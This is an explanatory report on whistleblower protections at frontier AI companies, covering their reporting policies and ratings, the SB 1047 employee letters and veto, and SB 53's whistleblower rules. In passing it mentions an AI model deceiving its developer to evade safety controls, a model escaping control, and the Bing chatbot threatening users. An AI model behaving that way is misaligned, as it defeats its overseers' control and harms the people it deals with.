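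Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong that the company had included them in severance agreements by default but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The removal began three days before the Right to Warn letter came out, so the Vox reports on OpenAI are a more likely cause than the letter.

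McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could reveal the agreements' existence. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, relays the charge that this claim of unclarity was "a straightforward lie". Former employees say the clauses were explicit and that Anthropic rejected at least one attempt to push back. The dispute about the old contracts also matters for the new ones, because outsiders have little besides Anthropic's word for what the new ones contain.

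Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, an arbitrator barred her, at Meta's request, from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her dispute is not mainly about AI, but an agreement that forbids all disparagement also forbids criticism over AI risk. The institute found no exception for safety concerns in Meta's policies.

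### Who reads an anonymous report

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In the three-page document, OpenAI (2024) told staff to take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. It forbade them from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously. OpenAI promised to investigate alleged misconduct, but said it would refer complaints about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible. It might therefore have sent the complaint from the employee with the weapons test to the people who had set the launch date, unless he could point to a broken law or company policy.

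The 13-page version of January 2026 would serve him better, because he would no longer have to argue that anyone broke a rule. OpenAI (2026) now has a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns", which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The examples include insufficient safeguards against known risks and gaps in the launch process.

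His report would go to the Compliance team, which runs the Integrity Line. Compliance would discuss it with people who know the subject, and the matter could end there if the team concluded that the right decision-makers were already dealing with the issue. Compliance could also escalate the report to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Every director would get the report at once in the system Saunders described, whereas at OpenAI one team decides whether the board hears about it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that whistleblowers could also report to a board member or committee, but its policy lists neither as a contact.

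In the misconduct section of its policy, OpenAI says it aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, it promises only to follow up and to tell the employee when the review is over. An employee who raises a safety concern two weeks before a model's launch could still be waiting for an answer when it is released.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside vendor, NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Complaints about him go to Anthropic's president.

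A separate policy on legal violations and other misconduct remains internal. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page also describes an alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. An employee worried about a danger that the RSP does not address would have to use the alert system, the forum or the internal policy.

AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That praise is a little generous, since California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, took effect two weeks later. OpenAI released its longer policy less than two weeks after that. The timing suggests that the law somewhat influenced both companies, though OpenAI told AIWI that it had started its revision before receiving the group's criticisms.

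Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct, which forbids retaliation, and on internal policies. In the winter 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company counted the code as a public whistleblowing policy and said it allowed anonymous reports with technical protection for the sender. The institute disagreed that the code qualified and recorded that Google DeepMind had no public-facing policy.

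Meta summarises its whistleblower policy in its code of conduct but keeps the full text internal. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a new protocol for AI risks. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive reports about his own decisions, such as a complaint that he was rushing a launch.

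xAI's policy is also private, and the company said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it applies only to xAI employees. In the winter 2025 survey, xAI said that it covered violations of law but did not select credible safety concerns that break no specific policy. It accepted anonymous reports without specifying any technical measures to protect the sender.

The signers asked for "verifiably" anonymous reporting. OpenAI writes that it has "no way to access the metadata" that could identify an anonymous sender. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside providers operate reporting channels for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This makes such a claim more believable, though the providers work for the companies. The institute rated nine companies and gave each of them zero for independent certification of its reporting system. Employees still mostly have to trust their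 employer that their reports are anonymous.

The letter asked for reports to go automatically to an independent organisation with technical expertise. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this. OpenAI employees may go to government authorities, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling the company first. This right is valuable, but employees have to make the report themselves. Anthropic has told the testing organisation METR once, informally, how staff were using Anthropic's reporting channel. It has also promised internal and external reviews of whether it follows its policy.

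AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they use any company's channel for a serious concern. According to figures it cites, in 2021, 75 per cent of SEC whistleblowers with successful cases had first reported inside their company, as had 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. The gap between the two figures suggests that telling the company first carries some risk, though less than the 95 per cent alone implies, because most whistleblowers report internally first anyway.

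### Going to the public

The companies have moved least on what employees may tell the public. In a note accompanying its 2026 policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which current and former employees may not do unless the law protects the disclosure. The signers had accepted a similar limit in their demand for a culture of open criticism. But in the policy itself, OpenAI classes any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. That would cover disclosing the weapons result, even if the employee revealed nothing about how the model works. OpenAI also asks staff to report misconduct they notice, so a colleague who learned that he had spoken to a journalist would be expected to report him.

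The rules are different in EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. In an appendix to the policy, the company acknowledges that EU law may protect someone who goes to the media after reporting a concern internally or to an authority and getting no appropriate action in time. The same may apply if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the letter's fourth demand, although the EU protection is for reports about breaches of EU law, and the signers also wanted to cover dangers that break no law. OpenAI offers no equivalent to its employees in San Francisco.

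The companies described their policies more favorably to the Future of Life Institute. In late 2025, the institute asked whether those policies explicitly protected employees who went to outside parties, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind chose the strongest answer available, that they broadly protected such disclosures. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, which is accurate but doesn't address disclosures to journalists. xAI said it protected only reports to a regulator.

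In 2026, the Future of Life Institute rated the companies' protection for responsible disclosure to the media, giving Google 10 out of 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. Google's score was based on its own survey answers. Outsiders can read OpenAI's policy, including its line about media leaks, but they cannot check Google's internal policies.

It is harder still to tell whether a company has a culture of open criticism. The institute collects reported incidents, but some are disputed. For example, a DeepMind engineer claims in a UK employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, and Google denies that it fired him for his opinions. The institute knew of no whistleblower or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since mid-2025. That is mildly encouraging, but there might also be no known incidents if employees were too frightened to complain.

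### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's scores come from 29 questions about each company's policy. The institute based most of them on international standards, including the ISO 37002 guideline for whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI. It scores each question from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey responses, and gives 0 if it has no information. It then averages the results across five areas, from reporting channels to AI-specific protections. All five companies in the table below except xAI scored higher in 2026 than in the summer 2025 and winter 2025 editions.

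| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Much of the improvement may come from companies disclosing more about their policies. Missing information counts as zero, so describing an existing policy raises a company's score. Google DeepMind's score more than tripled in the edition for which it first answered the survey questions, and Meta's more than doubled when it did the same. Either company may have improved its policy at the same time.

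The differences between the top three companies' scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, which lets investigators ask an anonymous sender questions, but OpenAI's policy describes exactly this. Full marks on that question would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google's.

None of the nine companies got any points for tracking what happens to reports, including whether the people who send them suffer retaliation. Only Meta scored above zero in the area that covers this kind of quality control, because it trains its staff. A high overall score is therefore evidence that a company has written a good policy, but not that the policy works.

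AIWI examined OpenAI's 2024 policy more closely, comparing it with the EU directive and with principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It had whistleblowing specialists review the analysis and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company.

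AIWI still thought that well-informed insiders might avoid the channel. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from the company's executives or whether an employee can appeal the outcome. It is also unclear whether a dismissed employee could enforce the promise not to retaliate. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, and AIWI warns that this right may override promises in an internal policy.

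### The demands, company by company

The marks below are based mostly on evidence from late 2025 to June 2026. "Unknown" means a company may have met the demand in unpublished documents.

| Company | No gagging of criticism over risk | Verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | No retaliation for going public after other processes fail |
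|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly met: dropped the clauses from its standard exit papers but keeps mutual ones | Partly met: has an anonymous line, but Compliance decides whether the board hears, and no independent body takes part | Partly met: encourages internal debate but bars public disclosure of confidential information | Not met: treats media leaks as misconduct, with a limited exception in the EU |
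| Anthropic | Met, by its own account: removed the clauses and promised not to enforce old ones against safety concerns | Partly met: has an anonymous line through an outside vendor, but an executive receives the reports | Partly met: has an internal forum for concerns, but scored 0 for protecting disclosure to the media | Unknown: claimed broad protection in a survey but scored 0 for disclosure to the media |
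| Google DeepMind | Unknown: scored 9 out of 10 for exceptions to such clauses, on its own survey answers | Partly met: reports having an anonymous channel but has not published the full policy | Unknown: has a public no-retaliation rule, but its detailed policies are internal | Unknown: scored 10 out of 10 on its own survey answers |
| Meta | Not met: enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director | Partly met: has a reporting line, but its planned AI protocol sends reports to executives | Not met: has barred a former director from criticising the company | Unknown: has not published its full policy and scored 0 |
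| xAI | Unknown: scored 0 for exceptions, which may only mean missing information | Not met: specifies no technical protection for anonymous senders | Not met: reported a policy that covers only violations of law | Not met: said it protects outside disclosure only to regulators |

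## The employee letters for California's SB 1047

In February 2024, four months before the Right to Warn letter, the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and guard against those dangers, and it would have protected employees who reported them to the state. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote two letters supporting the bill. The first, Saunders and Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), is dated 22 August and mainly answers OpenAI's objections. More than a hundred employees published the second on 9 September and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September.

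### What the bill required

SB 1047 placed duties on developers of "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, estimated that the most advanced existing models had used about a tenth of that computing power. The duties would therefore have applied first to future models.

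Developers had to guard against "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model committing serious crimes on its own.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that described its tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if it still posed an unreasonable risk. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and the attorney general could sue those that broke the rules.

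### The whistleblower clause

The version that the committee analysed in June already had a narrow whistleblower clause. A developer could not stop an employee from giving information to the attorney general, or punish her for it, if she had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's rules. Like California's existing whistleblower statute, the clause protected only reports of violations. The bill would have reduced this problem by creating safety duties that a company could violate, but those duties would have applied only to covered models.

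Legislators later widened the clause. *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* (2024), a summary by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the final version, which bound contractors as well as developers. Employees could go to the state's Labor Commissioner, who handles retaliation complaints, as well as to the attorney general. An employee who suffered retaliation could ask a court for a temporary order against the company while the case continued.

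The most important change was that employees no longer needed to point to a violation to report a model, if they had reason to think it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), this applied to any AI model capable of such harm, regardless of its training cost.

In the earlier example of the weapons test, suppose the employee's company had spent $80 million on computing power to train the model. The bill's safety duties would not have applied, so he would have had no violation to report under the June clause. Under the final clause, he could still have taken the test results to the attorney general if the weapon was a kind that causes mass casualties.

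His directors might have replied, as before, that a determined person could find the same instructions in a library. That would have been relevant, because the June version did not count harms from publicly accessible information as critical harms. But he needed only reasonable cause for his belief, and the attorney general could have judged the matter without relying on the directors' opinion.

The final bill also required developers to run an anonymous internal process for staff to report violations, misleading safety statements, and risks the company had not disclosed to employees. It required companies to display these rights in the workplace and have employees acknowledge a written notice every year. The attorney general or the Labor Commissioner could publish a complaint, with confidential parts removed, if they thought doing so would serve the public.

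### What the Right to Warn letter had to do with it

The committee's analysis, written for a hearing on 18 June, opens with the first three paragraphs of the Right to Warn letter and presents the bill as a way to strengthen the "weak obligations" that the signers complained about. Near the end, it lists Wiener's commitment to work with the Assembly's Judiciary Committee to expand the whistleblower protections.

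Legislators must have widened the clause by 3 July, within a month of the letter. The Markup described the wider clause on 12 August, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions of the bill on 20 June and 3 July, then none until 19 August.

The whistleblower protections may have had causes other than the letter. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add them because insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Vox's reports on OpenAI's exit papers explain her account at least as well as the letter does. Google employees had also called for whistleblower protections in 2021, after the company fired the two leaders of its Ethical AI team.

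The bill's whistleblower protections also did not come from the letter. The committee explained its amendments in detail and did not mention a new whistleblower clause, so the narrow clause must have been in the previous version. That version is dated 5 June, the day after the letter came out, and legislators are unlikely to have drafted the clause overnight.

The letter probably helped to widen the clause. Its signers had complained that whistleblower law dealt mainly with illegal activity, and the wider clause fixed that. A legislator who had read only about OpenAI's exit papers might have banned only such papers. Bauer-Kahan also came close to the letter's argument when she told The Markup that she wanted protection to extend to harms "that we cannot yet predict". But the letter's influence is an inference from the timing and the wording, and the Vox reports alone may have persuaded her.

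### The case against the bill

Most opponents objected to the safety duties. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Under SB 1047, a developer had the same duties whether its customers used a model to design proteins or to summarise meetings. The coalition also called the requirements vague and perhaps technically infeasible, and thought it unfair to hold developers liable for failing to foresee how others would use their models.

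That last complaint was especially serious for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Meta, which had released its Llama models this way, argued that developers would stop doing so if they were held responsible for every later use. The June amendments met part of this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. But the developer still had to guard against dangerous modifications by other people, unless those people retrained the model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, a little under a third of the amount that brought a new model under the bill.

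The committee itself doubted that developers could do this. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On these figures, someone could begin to change a model with about one 65-millionth of the data used to train it. The committee's solution was to let a new state body adjust the threshold from 2027. Supporters could add that the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Even so, a company considering an open release would have had to guess what a court would find reasonable.

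More than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that the bill could "kill California tech" and send developers to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed the claim about jail, which came from a provision that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Supporters pointed out that hardly any startup would spend $100 million on training a model. Opponents replied that startups build on open models and would suffer if large companies stopped releasing them.

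Legislators amended the bill again in August, making some changes that Anthropic had requested. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a letter from opponents dated 27 August, acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted amendments in good faith, but still considered the bill fundamentally flawed because it regulated the development of models. Several leading California Democrats also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed.

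The whistleblower clause caused much less argument. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about it in their long letters to lawmakers. Google declined to comment on it, and OpenAI said its policy already protected employees who raised issues with any government agency.

### The letter of 22 August

Saunders and Kokotajlo's letter came the day after OpenAI's opposition to the bill became public. They addressed it to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature, and signed it as former members of OpenAI's technical and policy staff. They wrote that they had joined the company to help make its technology safe and had resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop AI safely, honestly and responsibly. They said they were disappointed but not surprised by OpenAI's lobbying against SB 1047.

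The first half of the letter lists reasons not to trust OpenAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo cited the exit papers, a major security breach, the departures of leading safety researchers, and threats to users by the Bing chatbot, which was built on OpenAI's technology. They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but said that was because existing models were limited. They thought the companies' safety processes could not have coped with truly dangerous models.

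Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. This claim is weaker than it looks, because the letter's source is an interview with the colleague himself, Aschenbrenner. Their claim that GPT-4 went into use in India in violation of OpenAI's safety procedures has better support. It also came from Kokotajlo himself, in the New York Times article of 4 June. Microsoft at first disputed it, but after the article appeared it acknowledged that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's prior review.

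Kokotajlo also told CalMatters, in the article The Markup published, that SB 1047 would either have prevented the Indian test or led an employee to report it promptly. This is doubtful. By the committee's estimate, GPT-4 was well below the computing threshold, so Microsoft and OpenAI would have had no duties under the bill. The whistleblower clause covered smaller models, but only if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the committee thought it unlikely that GPT-4 could cause such harm. Kokotajlo's point would hold for a similar test of a much larger model.

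In the second half of the letter, Kokotajlo and Saunders answered OpenAI's objections in turn. OpenAI had argued that the federal government should deal with these risks and had pointed to existing federal efforts and proposed legislation. The two replied that these did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They did not expect Congress to act in time. If Congress acted later, it could override California's law, so the state would lose little by going first.

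They also argued that OpenAI had already agreed to most of what the bill required, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The main difference was that SB 1047 would make companies show the public that they were keeping these promises, and face consequences if they were not. This is a good argument against the claim that the duties were unworkable. It is weaker against a company that was willing to run the tests but did not want to defend its judgement about the results in court.

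OpenAI had warned that the bill might lead developers to leave California. Saunders and Kokotajlo called this fear "contrived" because the bill applied to anyone who did business in the state, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. They added that OpenAI had given similar warnings about the EU's AI Act and had not left Europe. An individual researcher or a small open-source group might still have preferred to work elsewhere, but the letter does not discuss open models. Meta raised that objection more than OpenAI, which did not release the weights of its best models.

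Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Altman, "our former boss", had asked Congress for regulation in 2023 but now opposed it when "actual regulation is on the table". They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had named its concerns, asked for amendments and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. They disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had obtained, but considered its approach constructive.

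OpenAI said it strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends. It had a fair point about Altman, since someone can want federal regulation and still oppose a particular state bill. Saunders and Kokotajlo were asking OpenAI to explain why, while Congress did nothing, it would not accept a light version of the regulation it claimed to want.

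### Less than the four demands

Saunders and Kokotajlo had both signed the Right to Warn letter in June, whose four demands included protection for employees who go public after other processes have failed. In August they praised SB 1047 for "only protecting disclosures to government officials", which they thought struck a careful balance with companies' intellectual property. The bill would have met only part of what the June letter asked for.

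| Demand of June 2024 | What SB 1047 would have done |
|---|---|
| No gagging of criticism over risk | Stopped companies from blocking reports to state officials, but left non-disparagement clauses in force for public criticism |
| Verifiably anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | Required an anonymous internal process and protected reports to two state officials, with no independent body |
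| Culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Nothing on what employees may tell the public |
| No retaliation for going public after other processes fail | No protection for going to the press, though officials could publish a complaint |

The last row matters most to an employee whose report leads to no action. If the attorney general read the weapons results and did nothing, the employee could not take them to a newspaper without risking his job and a lawsuit. State officials would decide whether the public heard about the danger. The fourth demand would eventually have let the employee make that decision himself.

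On the other hand, the bill would have made the protection state law, so employees would not have had to rely on a contract or internal policy that might be unenforceable. It also avoided Achiam's objection that safety staff would be free to publish whatever they judged necessary. Kokotajlo does not seem to have seen the bill as a replacement for the demands. He told CalMatters that it was a step in the right direction but not enough, and he still wanted companies to set up their own reporting channels.

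### The statement of 9 September

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate gave its final approval the next day, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill reached Newsom on the afternoon of 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to decide. That day, current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta published their statement on a website called Call to Lead.

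The short statement asks only that Newsom sign the bill. Its signers believed that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for such dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards, as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported. They called the bill "a meaningful step forward". Unlike Saunders and Kokotajlo, they did not attack any company's record.

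By calling testing "feasible", the employees answered one of the opponents' main arguments. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a group of technology developers called the AI Alliance, had argued that the bill's requirements were technically infeasible. Newsom could not settle that himself, but the employees had a better idea of what their companies could test. Their word is weaker evidence on the other part of the dispute, because a company that can test its own model may still be unable to prevent a stranger from retraining it.

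Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signers when the statement came out, while Axios reported around 120. By the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors were citing more than 120. More people may have signed during September, or Axios may have rounded up.

Thirty-seven of the 113 signers, about a third, worked for companies that opposed the bill, according to a San Francisco Standard count that Tech.co quotes. Nineteen were at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former employees, anonymous signers, and people whose employers did not oppose the bill. For example, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah signed after his company had come to cautiously favor the bill. Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI, also signed, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill.

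Leike, Saunders and Kokotajlo signed as former OpenAI employees. Hinton, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter without signing it, signed this one as a former Google employee.

The 37 were a big increase from June, when only five current employees had signed, four of them anonymously. But they were still a small minority of their companies' staff. OpenAI had well over a thousand employees, so its 15 signers were perhaps 1% of them. The signatures show that some insiders thought their employers were wrong about the bill, but are little evidence of what the rest thought.

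The September statement was easier to sign than the June letter because signers did not have to reveal anything confidential, claim that their employer had behaved badly or defend a right to leak. Signing still carried risks, because it meant publicly contradicting their employer while the company was lobbying the governor.

### The veto

Newsom had expressed doubts at a symposium in May, long before the bill reached him. He said that California had an obligation to lead on AI but would put itself in "a perilous position" if it overregulated. In his veto message, he objected that the bill was too broad and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them (Fortune, 2024). He wanted a law that focused on high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were based in California.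 He proposed that a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford develop new safeguards. Li had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup.

Newsom also complained that the bill left out smaller developers, according to CIO Dive. Wiener responded that the governor was criticising it both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while the bill could still be changed. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, published his reply in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).

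Wiener was right about the timing, but Newsom's two complaints are consistent. If danger depends on how people use a model, a law based on size will burden harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous uses of small ones. A small model trained specifically on data about viruses might help a terrorist more than a huge general-purpose chatbot. The bill's supporters could answer that the largest models were the most likely to develop unexpected dangerous abilities, and that a size threshold spared small companies the paperwork.

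None of Newsom's stated objections concerned whistleblowers. His complaint about smaller developers did not apply to the whistleblower clause, which covered dangers from any model. But a California governor can strike out individual items only from spending bills. Newsom had to accept or reject SB 1047 as a whole, so his veto blocked the whistleblower clause along with the safety duties.

It is hard to say whether the employees influenced Newsom before that. They were part of a much larger campaign that, by the sponsors' count, included more than 70 academic researchers, 180 artists, several unions and over 4,000 people who phoned the governor's office in September. Newsom refused the employees' request, but he did not criticise the whistleblower clause, and Wiener promised to return to the subject in the next session. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's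 SB 53, which included whistleblower protections, as his office announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).

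## Whistleblower law after the SB 1047 veto

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. On whistleblowers, the group largely agreed with the people who had signed the Right to Warn letter a year earlier.

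### From the working group to SB 53

The group drew on a survey of whistleblower laws in several jurisdictions and noted that many protect only reports of illegal conduct. They wrote that a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might clearly create a risk and still break no law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes their suggestion that lawmakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Scott Wiener's office, acknowledges that the group did not endorse any particular bill.

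Wiener put whistleblower protections into SB 53 early in 2025, before the group's report strengthened the case for them. He added rules on company transparency after the report came out.

Business groups had said little about the whistleblower clause in SB 1047, but the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that SB 53 rewrote "already robust" law for a single industry. They argued that existing law covered AI employees who reported illegal acts, and that tying protection to illegality made clear which reports were protected. This argument doesn't address the signers' complaint, which was about dangers that break no law. The associations also cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of safety violations, although that law deals mainly with fraud on shareholders.

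Their argument about vagueness was better. Researchers often disagree about what is risky, so companies and employees may not know which reports the law protects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, which supports broader protection, warns that people who are unsure whether a danger is big enough to qualify may keep quiet.

In early September 2025, legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents. Among other changes, they removed whistleblower protections for contractors, including the outside auditors and "red-teamers" whom companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that late amendments had weakened the safeguards and reduced the number of people who qualified for them. "Illusion" is too strong for the employees who do qualify, though there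 may not be many of them.

### Who may report what

SB 53's whistleblower chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In late January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two such companies from public information: OpenAI and xAI. Others may have passed the threshold without publishing their figures.

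Within those companies, the main protection is for a "covered employee", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to injury or loss of property, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

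Nobody knows how many employees that covers. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading would include only the members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risks. A court may eventually decide, but until then employees have to guess whether they are covered before they report anything.

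To be protected, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that it is putting the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or by escaping control.

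This definition excludes some very large dangers. If a person directs a model to attack a power grid, the attack does not qualify, however many people die, because it has human oversight. A chatbot that contributed to hundreds of separate suicides would not qualify either, because there would be no single incident.

SB 53's transparency rules apply to models above the computing threshold, but its whistleblower chapter lets employees report a danger from any general-purpose model their company develops. SB 1047's final clause had also covered smaller models. Under SB 53, however, the employer must have trained or started training at least one very large model, so the chapter doesn't protect employees of a small start-up.

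### Where a report may go

Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, to "a federal authority", to a manager, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They do not have to report to the company first. It is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and the list does not include journalists. The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain it under California's public records law.

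A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents these disclosures. It also may not sign a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting illegal conduct under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute. A developer therefore cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from reporting a dangerous test result to the attorney general. But SB 53 does not ban clauses that forbid public criticism, and it does not mention former employees. Kokotajlo would have faced much the same choice over his exit papers if the law had been in force in 2024.

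Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. Directors might otherwise never see these reports. At OpenAI, for example, the Compliance team decides which concerns reach the board. However, a quarterly summary could still arrive after the model in question has gone on sale.

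The law does not require an outside body to receive the reports, or any proof that the channel is anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI points out that companies are not explicitly barred from trying to identify the sender, which is easier if only a small group may use the channel. It also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who sends an honest but poorly supported report, and whose name gets out, may therefore have no claim under the new chapter.

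### If the company retaliates

A covered employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard matters because retaliation is so hard to prove.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The burden of proof in SB 53 is meant for disputes like this, where outsiders cannot tell who is right, but it would probably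 not help her because the concerns described were not about a catastrophic risk.

While a case continues, a judge can issue a temporary order against the company. When deciding whether to do so, the judge must consider whether the retaliation might scare other employees into staying silent. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover lawyer's fees.

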